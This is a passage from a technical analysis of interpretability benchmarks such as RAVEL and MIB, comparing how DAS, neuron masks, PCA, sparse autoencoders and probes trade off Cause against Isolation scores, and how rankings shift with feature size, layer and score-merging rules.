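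The two cities' target read-outs differ by 2.0, and their other read-outs also differ by 2.0 (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1). A perfect swap would change the target read-out by 2.0 and leave the other unchanged.

Let the feature be a single direction w of length one. Swapping it moves the base vector by (w · (2, 1)) w, where (2, 1) is the source vector minus the base vector. If w is a, the base moves by (2, 0), which shifts the target read-out by the full 2.0 and the other read-out by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If w is c = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to b, the base moves 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0 along c, which is a change of (0.8, −0.6). This shifts the target read-out by only 0.8 and the other by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

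If the swap has to work for any pair of cities, a is the only direction that always moves the target read-out all the way, and c is the only one that never moves the other read-out. The Cause loss is therefore lowest at a and the isolation loss at c. A loss that combines them is lowest at a direction between a and c. If we add the squared errors of the two read-outs with equal weight, and the differences between cities are spread evenly over all directions, the best direction is about (0.95, −0.32).

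| Direction swapped | Loss it minimizes | Target read-out moves by | Other read-out moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | Cause | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| c = (0.8, −0.6) | Isolation | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.95, −0.32) | Both, equally weighted | 1.5 | 0.5 |

RAVEL scores the model's answers, not how far each read-out moves, so the compromise can score higher than either extreme. Suppose the model switches to the source's value once a read-out has moved more than halfway (more than 1.0). Then a passes the Cause test but fails the Isolation test, and c does the opposite. The compromise passes both, although it moves neither read-out by exactly the right amount.

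A neuron mask cannot make this compromise, because it can swap the first neuron (which is the same as a), the second, or both, but not a slanted direction such as c. Changing the mask's loss helps only if some set of neurons separates the attributes.

DAS can choose any direction, but the conflict remains even when it uses more dimensions. The subspace must contain a to move the target read-out fully for every possible difference, and it must be perpendicular to b to leave the other read-out unchanged. Both can hold only if a and b are perpendicular. The conflict arises partly because DAS is restricted to rotations. Moving the base by (2, −1.5) would shift the target read-out by 2.0 and leave the other unchanged, and an invertible linear map that used the two read-outs as coordinates would produce that move. Geiger and colleagues note that their method allows other invertible maps, including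 non-linear ones, but that these are harder to implement efficiently.

PCA and the probe choose their directions from the data, so these can change even when the model's read-outs stay the same. Suppose the two neurons vary equally across cities and have a correlation of 0.5. The first principal component is then (0.71, 0.71). Swapping along it moves the target read-out by 1.5 and the other by 2.1, more than the cities differ.

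The probe would not find *a* here either. Deleting *a* leaves the second neuron, and a classifier could still partly predict the target from it because the two neurons are correlated. For a version of the game that uses linear regression, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the best direction to delete is the covariance between the vectors and the target. In this example that is (0.89, 0.45), which happens to point from the base to the source. Although this direction is best for erasing the target from this data, it gives no isolation, because swapping along it moves both read-outs by the full 2.0.

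### One name, different training

Method names don't mean the same thing in every paper. Huang and colleagues write that the original objectives of DBM and DAS optimize only the Cause score. This is true of their DAS loss, in which the right answer is always the source's value. But Geiger and colleagues define DAS more generally. Their right answer is whatever a causal model outputs after the same swap, and it may be the answer the network gave before the swap.

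In one DAS experiment, a network receives two pairs of objects and determines whether both pairs match or neither does. The causal model has a variable for each pair, and DAS learns a subspace for each variable. This version of DAS already trains for a kind of isolation, because if swapping the subspace for the first pair also changed the network's result for the second, the final output would often be wrong and the loss would rise.

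Mueller and colleagues use the general definition in MIB. Their causal model for cities looks up the continent, country and language and outputs the one the question is about, so swapping the continent changes the right answer only if the question is about the continent. DAS trains to match these answers, so a single loss covers both cause and isolation as long as the training pairs include questions about the swapped attribute and questions about the others.

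If half of the training pairs are about the target, like half of the test pairs, the target gets half of the weight and the other attributes share the rest, as in RAVEL's multi-task DAS. But MIB has two other attributes to preserve, while RAVEL has five, and MIB fixes the size of the subspace at an eighth of the residual stream instead of tuning it.

| Name | Training in RAVEL | Training in MIB |
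|---|---|---|
| DAS | Swaps that should change the answer | Swaps labeled by the causal model, which may or may not change the answer |
| DBM | The same swaps as DAS, with a sparsity penalty | The same swaps as DAS, without a penalty |
| PCA and sparse autoencoder | A classifier picks the coordinates | A mask trained on swaps picks the coordinates |

DBM stands for differential binary masking in RAVEL, but the main text of MIB expands it as desiderata-based masking and cites Davies and colleagues among its sources. The last row matters most for comparisons between the benchmarks. For PCA and sparse autoencoders, RAVEL chooses the coordinates that predict the attribute, while MIB chooses those whose swaps give the right answers. In MIB, both methods therefore get the kind of supervision that RAVEL reserves for DBM and DAS.

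DAS in MIB is therefore closer to multi-task DAS in RAVEL than to plain DAS, and its results are not comparable with RAVEL's results for plain DAS. MIB also reports one accuracy for the whole mix of questions, as does *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the same problem. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes another method for locating causal variables, tests pairs that should change the variable separately from pairs that should not.

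## How does the order of methods change between the two scores on RAVEL?

Of the seven methods that Huang and colleagues compared on Llama2-7B, PCA changes the target attribute most often and preserves the other attributes least often. Multi-task DAS preserves the others most often but ranks sixth at changing the target.

Huang and colleagues rank methods by the Disentangle score, but their appendix also gives the Cause and Isolation scores used to compute it for each of the 23 attributes. The figures below are averages of these scores, taken first over the attributes of each entity type and then over the five types. They are for the Entity setting, where the test entities are new to the method.

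| Method | Cause | Isolation | Rank on Cause | Rank on Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 53.1 | 25.8 | 1 | 7 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Multi-task DBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 3 | 5 |
| Neuron mask (DBM) | 43.3 | 61.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial probe | 38.3 | 59.4 | 5 | 6 |
| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 6 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 29.2 | 67.9 | 7 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With d for the difference between a method's two ranks and n for the number of methods,

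$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 92}{7\times 48}\approx -0.64$$

Seven methods form 21 pairs, and in 15 of them the method with the higher Cause score has the lower Isolation score. In the other six, one method scores higher on both. DAS beats the neuron mask, multi-task DBM and the adversarial probe on both scores, the neuron mask and multi-task DBM each beat the probe, and multi-task DAS beats the sparse autoencoder. So PCA, DAS and multi-task DAS are the only methods that no other method beats on both scores.

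But with only seven methods, a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur about one time in seven even if the two orders were unrelated. PCA also contributes a lot to the correlation, which is −0.43 without it.

PCA's first place on Cause is weak evidence that it locates variables well. Its best setting was usually the one that swapped the most components, and swapping most of a vector changes the target along with everything else. Ranking by Cause alone would make PCA look like the best of the seven methods at locating variables, even though it preserves the other attributes only about a quarter of the time.

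### Cities, verbs and the other entity types

The table below gives each method's rank on Cause, followed by its rank on Isolation.

| Method | City | Nobel laureate | Verb | Physical object | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 6 / 7 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 7 |
| DAS | 1 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 4 |
| Multi-task DBM | 3 / 3 | 2 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 6 | 2 / 6 |
| Neuron mask (DBM) | 2 / 4 | 6 / 3 | 2 / 6 | 6 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
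| Adversarial probe | 5 / 5 | 7 / 2 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 7 / 2 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 2 | 7 / 4 | 7 / 5 |
| Rank correlation | −0.14 | −0.61 | −0.96 | −0.43 | −0.50 |

Multi-task DAS is always first on Isolation and PCA is always last. The ranks of most other methods vary. The neuron mask, for example, is second on Cause for cities and verbs but fifth or sixth for everything else.

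Cities show the weakest overall pattern between the two scores, but also one of the clearest reversals. DAS ranks first on Cause (73.0) and sixth on Isolation (51.3). Swapping the feature DAS learned for any city attribute tended to change the continent and time zone too.

The correlation varies because methods can differ in two ways. A method that separates the attributes better than another tends to score higher on both Cause and Isolation, while one that just swaps more of the entity scores higher on Cause and lower on Isolation. The correlation gets closer to −1 as the differences in how much the methods swap grow relative to the differences in how well they separate the attributes.

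Verbs are an extreme example. PCA scores 78.6 on Cause and 4.0 on Isolation, while multi-task DAS scores 8.8 and 90.2. But the two scores sum to between 83 and 104 for every method, so methods with higher Cause scores generally have lower Isolation scores, and hardly any method stands out on the two combined. For cities, the sum ranges from about 77 for PCA to about 147 for multi-task DAS, so the quality of the features has more influence on the order.

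Verbs are also hard because hardly any two share a past tense, so a classifier trained on the past tenses of some verbs cannot name the past tense of a new one. On unseen verbs, linear probes had 0% accuracy on past tense, singular form and pronunciation, and 3% on definition. To transfer a new verb's past tense, a method may have to copy whatever identifies the verb, which also copies its definition and pronunciation.

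Cause scores for years were also low for Nobel laureates. No method scored above 2.3 for the birth year of a new laureate, and only PCA (22.7) and multi-task DBM (19.3) scored above 5 for award year. The order of methods on Cause for laureates therefore depends mostly on country of birth, field and gender. Much of PCA's lead comes from country of birth, where it scored 70.0 and the next best method scored 49.0.

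### Familiar entities

In the Context setting, where the entities are familiar and the prompt templates are new, the overall rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. It is −0.82 for verbs, −0.50 for occupations and −0.14 for cities, and close to zero for laureates (0.04) and physical objects (0.07).

The next table compares the two settings. It leaves out cities, because Huang and colleagues tested them at a different layer from the other four types.

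| Method | Cause, new entities | Cause, familiar entities | Isolation, new entities | Isolation, familiar entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 55.9 | 56.5 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| Multi-task DBM | 43.5 | 45.6 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| DAS | 41.4 | 60.6 | 68.6 | 53.8 |
| Neuron mask (DBM) | 38.9 | 38.8 | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 36.3 | 43.3 | 61.3 | 59.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 30.6 | 32.5 | 64.4 | 59.3 |
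| Multi-task DAS | 26.3 | 46.4 | 87.3 | 82.3 |

On familiar entities, DAS overtakes PCA on Cause, and multi-task DAS rises from last place to third. Both DAS methods gain about 20 points, while PCA and the neuron mask hardly change. Multi-task DAS loses only 5 points on Isolation. For laureates, multi-task DAS ranks first on both scores, with 51.5 on Cause and 86.9 on Isolation.

Multi-task DAS has a low Cause score in the Entity setting largely because it fails to generalize to new entities. Its rank wrongly suggests that it cannot change one attribute without disturbing the others. However, some of its gain on familiar entities may come from memorization.

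### Larger features raise Cause and lower Isolation

Huang and colleagues plotted each method's two scores at three feature sizes, from about 1% of the coordinates to about 50%. Larger features generally had higher Cause scores and lower Isolation scores. Sun and colleagues made a similar plot for Llama3-8B, comparing their own method with multi-task DAS and a sparse autoencoder.

Part of this effect has nothing to do with finding the right feature. Suppose the feature is a randomly chosen subspace with k of the n dimensions. The swap adds WᵀW(h′ − h) to the base vector, and averaged over random subspaces, WᵀW equals k/n times the identity matrix. A linear read-out r therefore moves, on average, by

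$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\cdot W^{\top}W(h'-h)\big]=\frac{k}{n}\; r\cdot(h'-h)$$

In a 4,096-dimensional space, replacing a random 128-dimensional subspace with its source values moves the read-out of every attribute, including the target, about 3% of the way to its source value. Replacing a random 2,048-dimensional subspace moves each read-out halfway. A large feature can therefore get a fairly high Cause score without containing anything specific to the target attribute.

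*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for subspace size. The study swaps subspaces of 64 to 2,048 dimensions between contexts in Llama-3.1 70B. The effects grew with size, but at each size the chosen subspace did better than random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. RAVEL's published results have no such control.

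Each pair of scores in RAVEL's results is one point on the trade-off curve that a method's Cause and Isolation scores trace as its feature grows. Huang and colleagues chose this point by tuning for the Disentangle score on development data. If the curve is smooth, enlarging the feature slightly from there would gain as much Cause as it loses in Isolation. The point is well defined if the curve bends sharply. But if the curve is nearly a straight line along which the two scores have a constant sum, all points are about equally good, and small random variations in the development data determine which one is reported.

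That seems to have happened with DAS on verbs:

| Verb attribute | Cause | Isolation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 92.0 | 11.9 | 103.9 |
| Singular | 85.8 | 13.6 | 99.4 |
| Pronunciation | 19.5 | 89.4 | 108.9 |
| Definition | 12.0 | 90.3 | 102.3 |

DAS replaced nearly everything about the verb for past tense and singular, but changed very little for pronunciation and definition. Its verb averages, 52.3 on Cause and 51.3 on Isolation, combine these extremes, and no individual feature scores near them. The sparse autoencoder's verb features split in the same way. The subspace sizes for DAS increased by a factor of four at each step, which probably made such extremes more likely.

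The results for the two neuron masks, plain DBM and multi-task DBM, are further evidence that the stopping point matters. Multi-task DBM scores higher on Isolation than plain DBM for cities and verbs, as one would expect. But for laureates, objects and occupations, it scores lower on Isolation, by 18.5, 14.6 and 8.8 points, and higher on Cause, by 7.4, 19.2 and 13.7 points.

Plain DBM's sparsity penalty probably explains why it scored higher on Isolation than the multi-task mask. For an object's size, the plain mask scored 98.0 on Isolation and 2.0 on Cause, while the multi-task mask scored 74.5 and 27.5. The plain mask's high Isolation score here comes from changing the model very little, so it does not show that training for isolation made the masks worse at isolating.

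DAS and its multi-task version differ in the expected direction. In the Entity setting, adding the isolation term raised Isolation and lowered Cause for all five entity types, by an average of 22.6 and 15.2 points respectively. Some of this difference could come from subspace size, which Huang and colleagues tuned separately for each method, but the direction is too consistent to be an accident of tuning.

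A smaller experiment shows a single method landing at opposite ends of its curve. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used 40 cities from RAVEL and only two attributes, country and continent. They trained both a neuron mask and DAS to change one attribute and preserve the other. These are the results at layer 1:

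| Method | Target | Share of coordinates swapped | Cause | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron mask | Country | 89% | 96 | 46 |
| Neuron mask | Continent | 12% | 48 | 97 |
| DAS | Country | 76% | 94 | 93 |
| DAS | Continent | 21% | 94 | 99 |

The neuron mask looks strong on Cause and weak on Isolation for the country feature, and the opposite for the continent feature. In both cases it got almost all the questions about countries right and about half of the questions about continents. Probably about half of the pairs shared a continent, so the mask could get those right whatever it swapped. It apparently found no set of neurons that separates the two attributes, so it swapped nearly everything when the target was the country and very little when the target was the continent.

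DAS did well on both scores, even though it swapped 76% of its coordinates to change the country attribute. So a large feature can still isolate an attribute if the method has found directions that separate the attributes. However, the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities, which makes the task much easier than RAVEL's Entity setting.

### The layer matters too

Huang and colleagues measured the scores of multi-task DAS across the layers of Llama2-7B, using the country of new cities as the target. In the early layers, the features failed to generalize and Cause was low. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 onward. Isolation was only about 50% at layer 8 but rose to about 80% by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked.

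Changing the layer can therefore shift Isolation by 30 points, but the methods ranked second to sixth on average Isolation span only 8.5 points. If one of those methods works best at a different layer from the others, the choice of layer could easily reorder them.

Huang and colleagues used layer 7 for every entity type except cities. That layer is just before city features began to generalize. If other entity types behave like cities, using layer 7 would particularly hurt a method that is weak on new entities, such as multi-task DAS. Consistent with this, multi-task DAS scored about 57 on Cause for new cities but averaged only 26 for the other four types.

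Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They ran multi-task DAS on Llama3-8B and reported that the best layer was between 10 and 15 for every entity type. Their test prompts were new, but nearly all the entities had appeared in training, so their results are most comparable to those from RAVEL's Context setting.

| Entity type | Layer, Llama2-7B | Cause / Isolation, Llama2-7B | Cause / Isolation, Llama3-8B |
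|---|---|---|---|
| City | 16 | 55.4 / 85.9 | 55.8 / 77.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 7 | 51.5 / 86.9 | 56.0 / 93.5 |
| Verb | 7 | 26.8 / 80.8 | 74.3 / 79.6 |
| Physical object | 7 | 61.4 / 85.5 | 85.0 / 97.9 |
| Occupation | 7 | 45.8 / 75.9 | 50.7 / 88.1 |

Cause scores for cities, which both groups tested in the middle of the model, are almost the same in the two experiments. Scores for the four types that Huang and colleagues tested at layer 7 are higher in the newer experiment, for example by 24 points for objects and 48 for verbs.

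Besides a different layer, Sun and colleagues used a stronger model, Llama3-8B, and fewer attributes for two of the types. Their verb test covers only past tense and singular. Multi-task DAS scored low on both in Llama2-7B (17.3 and 24.3 in the Context setting), so the gap on matching attributes is even wider than the table suggests. Whatever explains the gap, multi-task DAS does not always rank last on Cause for verbs.

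A layer can also be too late for a swap to work well. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, Chaudhary and Geiger found that DAS scored around 95 up to layer 7 and then declined. They attribute this to the model moving information about the city from the city's token to other tokens. A swap at the city's token then has less information to change, which would lower the Cause score however well the method chooses directions.

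Changing how a method chooses tokens can be enough to reverse the order. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of their method on cities, both trained with the same loss. The version that must treat the base and source inputs alike when choosing tokens scored 76.9 on Cause and 90.9 on Isolation. The version that can choose different kinds of token in the two inputs scored lower on Cause (70.8) but higher on Isolation (93.9).

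### How much could be chance?

Huang and colleagues ran each method only once. Chanin's threshold for telling two single-run Cause scores apart is about 7.5 points, but it should be smaller when the scores are averages over five entity types. If the score for each type is about as noisy as Chanin's and the errors are independent, the threshold falls to 7.5 / √5, or about 3.4 points.

By that standard, the 0.9-point gap on Cause between DAS and multi-task DBM is not meaningful, and the 3.3-point gap between multi-task DAS and the sparse autoencoder is borderline. PCA's 5.4-point lead over DAS looks more reliable. On Isolation, the neuron mask, multi-task DBM and the adversarial probe are within 1.6 points of each other, so their order is essentially unknown. Multi-task DAS's first place and PCA's last place on Isolation are by far the most reliable results, since gaps of 20 and 34 points separate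 them from the other methods.

The threshold is only a rough guide, because Chanin measured the noise of one sparse autoencoder and DAS has its own sources of variation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports the results of running the same code with the same random seed on two different graphics processors. In one GPT-2 configuration, several detection measures differed by up to 0.21 between the two, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this partly to DAS finding different solutions on different hardware, so it relies only on averages over many configurations. These measures are not Cause or Isolation scores, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single DAS run.

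### Comparing methods at the same isolation

A fairer comparison would fix one score and compare methods on the other. For example, it could measure how often each method changes the target attribute while preserving the others at least 65% of the time. Doing this properly requires new experiments, but the published scores are enough for a rough estimate.

Suppose an experimenter applies a method's swap in a randomly chosen fraction p of the tests and leaves the model alone in the rest. Doing nothing scores about 0 on Cause and 95.4 on Isolation, so if the method's own scores are C and I, the mixture scores

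$$\text{Cause}=pC,\qquad \text{Iso}=pI+(1-p)\times 95.4$$

To raise Isolation to a chosen level L, the experimenter sets p = (95.4 − L) / (95.4 − I). For example, PCA needs p = 0.43 to reach an Isolation score of 65.2, which lowers its Cause score from 53.1 to 23.0. A method that already exceeds the chosen level can keep its published score. The two levels in the table are the Isolation scores of DAS and multi-task DAS.

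| Method | Published Cause | Cause with Isolation of at least 65.2 | Cause with Isolation of at least 87.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 53.1 | 23.0 | 5.8 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 47.7 | 12.0 |
| Multi-task DBM | 46.8 | 40.7 | 10.2 |
| Neuron mask (DBM) | 43.3 | 38.0 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial probe | 38.3 | 32.1 | 8.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 29.2 | 29.2 | 8.1 |

PCA falls from first place to last at both levels. DAS is best at the lower level, and multi-task DAS is far ahead at the higher one. So even when methods are compared at equal isolation, their order depends on how much disturbance one is willing to accept.

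These figures are lower bounds. Flipping a coin to decide whether to apply a method is a crude way to reduce its effect, and retuning the method would probably work better. A smaller DAS subspace might well score above 12.0 on Cause while keeping Isolation at 87.8. Multi-task DAS and the sparse autoencoder could likewise give up their excess Isolation at the lower level to gain Cause. The estimates show that PCA's lead comes from the balance of Cause and Isolation at which it was measured, but they are too rough to rank methods whose figures are close.

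Comparing the methods' whole curves would settle more. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use such curves in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* to study a related problem, activation steering, which alters a model's hidden vectors to make it express a concept or adopt a style. Steering has a strength setting that works much like feature size. Raising it increases the intended effect but also the side effects, such as less fluent or less relevant answers. Yang and colleagues vary the strength of each adjustable method and plot the intended effect against the side effects. They compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models.

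Comparing whole curves can show whether one method is better than another or was just applied more strongly, which single points often can't show. No activation-steering method had a stronger effect than a simple baseline, a steering prompt written by a language model, without also causing more side effects. On the larger model, one method raised the score for expressing the concept by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but it also caused side effects. Judged by the intended effect alone, that method would have seemed plainly better.

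A comparable test on RAVEL would need more than three feature sizes per method and separate curves for each entity type, since an average can combine opposite extremes, as it did for DAS on verbs. It would also need to search over layers separately for each method. Yang and colleagues run all their single-site methods at layer 20, which keeps conditions equal but could favor methods that suit that layer. Comparing each method with random subspaces of the same size, and running each setting several times, would show how much of a curve comes from size or chance.

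DAS and multi-task DAS could lie on the same curve, because their losses differ only in the weight of the isolation term, which is 0 in DAS and 1 in multi-task DAS. Weights between 0 and 1 would fill in the curve between their published scores, and weights above 1 would extend it. Using the same weights at a fixed subspace size would separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of swapping more dimensions, which the published results mix.

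## What happens to the order when the two scores are merged into one number?

Multi-task DAS ranks first of the seven methods on new entities by RAVEL's main metric, the Disentangle score, with 60.1. DAS follows with 56.5, then multi-task DBM (53.7) and the neuron mask (52.2). The adversarial probe, the sparse autoencoder and PCA score lower. Huang and colleagues describe the score as a weighted average of Cause and Isolation, but they give the two equal weights. Depending on the weights and the kind of average used, DAS, PCA or multi-task DBM can come first instead.

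### Changing the weights

Let w be the weight on Cause, somewhere between 0 and 1. The merged score is then

$$\text{Score}_w = w\cdot\text{Cause}+(1-w)\cdot\text{Iso}$$

Suppose one method leads by ΔC points on Cause and another leads by ΔI points on Isolation. They tie when

$$w=\frac{\Delta I}{\Delta C+\Delta I}$$

When the two scores are merged into a weighted average, the top method depends on the weight given to Cause. Multi-task DAS ranks first when that weight is below about 0.60, DAS ranks first from there to about 0.88, and PCA ranks first above that. DAS scores 15.3 points higher than multi-task DAS on Cause and 22.6 points lower on Isolation, so the two tie at a Cause weight of 22.6 / 37.9, or about 0.60. PCA scores 5.4 points higher than DAS on Cause and 39.3 points lower on Isolation, so those two tie at about 0.88.

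| Weight on Cause | Multi-task DAS | DAS | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.0 | 60.8 | 32.7 |
| 0.50 | 60.1 | 56.5 | 39.5 |
| 0.75 | 46.3 | 52.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.90 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 50.4 |

No weight puts any of the other four methods first, because either DAS or multi-task DAS beats each of them on both scores.

Multi-task DAS's win at equal weights is probably not due to chance. The rough margin of error for a gap between two overall Cause scores was 3.4 points. If the true gap between DAS and multi-task DAS were that much larger or smaller than measured, the two would tie at a Cause weight between 0.55 and 0.66, which is still above 0.5. But a user who cares about Cause twice as much as Isolation (a Cause weight of 0.67) should prefer DAS.

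The weight at which the two methods tie also depends on the type of entity. For Nobel laureates, DAS overtakes multi-task DAS only at a weight of 0.84. For verbs, it overtakes at 0.47, so DAS is ahead in the plain average, by 51.8 to 49.5. For physical objects, DAS leads by 61.1 to 60.9, a difference too small to be meaningful.

On familiar entities, Multi-task DAS ranks first up to a weight of about 0.68, and DAS ranks first above that. PCA never ranks first because DAS beats it on both scores.

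Very low weights on the cause score create a different problem, because the merged score then hardly rewards changing the target attribute. If every attribute counted equally, the target would make up a sixth of the score for a city and a quarter for a verb, and the rest would come from preserving the other attributes. Multi-task DAS would then average 75.0 on new entities, while leaving the model unchanged would score about 74.

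### Harmonic means

A harmonic mean is a common alternative when a high value on one score shouldn't make up for a low value on the other:

$$H=\frac{2\cdot\text{Cause}\cdot\text{Iso}}{\text{Cause}+\text{Iso}}$$

If both scores are 50, their harmonic mean H is also 50. If they are 90 and 10, the plain average is still 50, but H is 18. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause score near zero, so its H is also near zero, while its plain average is 48.

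An extra point on the lower score raises the harmonic mean, H, more than an extra point on the higher one. A point of Cause raises H by (Iso / Cause)² times as much as a point of Isolation. This ratio is 7.3 for multi-task DAS, which scores 87.8 on Isolation and 32.5 on Cause, but only 1.9 for DAS. The relative weight of the two scores therefore varies between methods, and a method with unequal scores gets a lower H than one with equal scores and the same average.

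The result also depends on when one does the averaging. One can average Cause and Isolation over everything first and then take a single harmonic mean. Or one can take a harmonic mean for each attribute and average those, first within each entity type and then over the five types. For a plain average the two procedures give the same answer. For a harmonic mean they don't, as these figures, calculated from the published scores for new entities, show:

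| Method | Plain average | Harmonic mean of the overall scores | Harmonic mean per attribute, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 47.4 | 42.1 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 55.1 | 44.6 |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
| Neuron mask (DBM) | 52.2 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 46.5 | 35.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 40.9 | 25.9 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 34.8 | 28.8 |

A different method ranks first in each column. Multi-task DAS drops to fourth in the second column. Multi-task DBM ranks first in the third, although DAS beats it on both overall scores.

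Most of this comes from the verbs. DAS's average scores on verbs look balanced, with a harmonic mean of 51.8, but its features for individual attributes swapped either too much or too little. For the past tense, DAS scored 92.0 and 11.9, a harmonic mean of 21.1, while multi-task DBM scored 70.5 and 32.8, a harmonic mean of 44.8. Their plain averages for that attribute are almost identical (52.0 and 51.7). Across the four verb attributes, the harmonic means average 38.1 for multi-task DBM, 24.4 for DAS and 14.6 for multi-task DAS. Without verbs, multi-task DBM would lead the other two by only about two points.

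Averaging per attribute seems better, since a method proposes a separate feature for each attribute, and a low cause score for one feature doesn't make up for a low isolation score for another. However, neither harmonic ranking is quite fair, because Huang and colleagues chose each feature's size to get the best plain average on development data. If they had tuned for a harmonic mean, DAS would probably have had more balanced features for verbs and a higher score.

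Multi-task DAS ranks first on familiar entities under all three rules. It scores 65.6 on the plain average, 61.0 on the harmonic mean of the overall scores and 58.1 on the per-attribute version. DAS is second under each rule, with 57.3, 56.6 and 50.7. The choice of rule therefore matters most for new entities, where multi-task DAS has low Cause scores.

### Which rule suits which purpose?

A weighted average of the cause and isolation scores can be read as a success rate. Suppose someone swaps the continent feature and then asks the model many questions about the city, with a fraction w about the continent and the rest spread evenly over the other attributes. The share of right answers equals the weighted average with weight w on the cause score. The Disentangle score is this share when half of the questions are about the target attribute.

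The weight should also reflect whether one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If someone wants to change a single fact and leave the rest of a working system undisturbed, the weight on Cause should be low. The candidates must then include the unaltered model, because it beats all seven methods below a weight of about 0.19. A high weight makes sense for someone who wants to find every direction that could affect an answer and will sort out the side effects later.

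A harmonic mean fits the scientific claim better. The claim that a subspace carries the continent, and not the language or the country, has two parts, and a feature that fails either test doesn't support it. The harmonic mean isn't a success rate, though, and the more direct measure would be the share of swaps that change the target and also preserve another attribute of the same city. Published averages only give bounds on that share. If both tests used the same pairs of entities, it would lie between 20% and 32% for multi-task DAS and between 13% and 48% for DAS. The first range lies inside the second, so the published scores don't show which method would do better.

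Researchers who study activation steering face the same choice, and some use the harmonic mean. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) do so in *From Directions to Regions*, following the steering benchmark AxBench. They have a language model rate each steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the intended concept, and again for fluency, then take the harmonic mean of the two ratings. Text that just repeats the concept's name might get 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency, and fluent text with no trace of the concept would get 0 and 2. A plain average would give both texts 1, but the harmonic mean gives both 0.

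The harmonic mean can still hide that two methods rank in opposite orders on the two scores. Shafran and colleagues propose a method for finding features, described below, and compare it with sparse autoencoders at two layers of each of two models. Steering with sparse autoencoder features produced slightly more fluent text on average at all four layers, but the proposed method expressed the concepts more strongly and had the higher merged score in most settings.

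### One accuracy for both demands

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues merge the two tests before computing any score. Their version of RAVEL covers only the continent, country and language of cities, and half of the questions for each target are about the target itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all these questions that the language model answers correctly after the swap.

With this mix, the accuracy is the midpoint of a cause score and an isolation score, like the Disentangle score, but nobody can recover the two scores from the accuracy. If the accuracy is a%, Cause can be anything from 2a − 100 to 100. For example, a feature could score 67% by always changing the target and preserving the others a third of the time, or by changing the target a third of the time and always preserving the others.

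Mueller and colleagues drop every example that the unaltered model gets wrong. They then try swaps at two places, the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and keep the better one at each layer. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is the average over all layers and the second is the result at the best layer.

| Method | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: country | Gemma-2: language | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: country | Llama-3.1: language |
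|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 / 85 | 57 / 67 | 62 / 70 | 75 / 83 | 58 / 64 | 63 / 70 |
| Neuron mask (DBM) | 66 / 71 | 53 / 65 | 54 / 58 | 68 / 80 | 53 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| PCA with a mask | 63 / 70 | 47 / 53 | 50 / 56 | 62 / 74 | 48 / 54 | 53 / 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a mask | 64 / 72 | 49 / 56 | 53 / 59 | 64 / 72 | 50 / 57 | 55 / 57 |
| Full replacement | 48 / 62 | 49 / 57 | 45 / 56 | 53 / 62 | 47 / 53 | 47 / 57 |

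DAS comes first in every column, whichever figure you use. This version of DAS trains on both kinds of question, so the result agrees with RAVEL, where multi-task DAS also came first. The neuron mask is second in most columns. PCA and the sparse autoencoder do no better overall than the plain neurons, though here a mask trained on swaps picks their coordinates.

The country column for Gemma-2 is the oddest. At the best layer, full replacement scores 57, ahead of the sparse autoencoder (56) and PCA (53), although it does nothing to isolate the variable. Mueller and colleagues describe full replacement as a complete failure on this task.

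Knowing what an intervention with no effect would score helps explain the 57. Because of the filtering, such an intervention would pass every question about the other attributes and get 50 points for that. It would also pass questions about the target whenever the two cities share a value for it. Shafran and colleagues list scores for the sparse autoencoder and the neuron mask at every layer, and these suggest how often that happens. In the last six layers of Llama-3.1, both methods score between 50.4 and 50.7 on country and between 55.6 and 55.9 on language. The sparse autoencoder stays between 62.4 and 62.6 on continent. Two different methods would be unlikely to agree this closely unless their swaps had stopped affecting the answer. If so, about 1% of the pairs share a country, 11% a language and 25% a continent.

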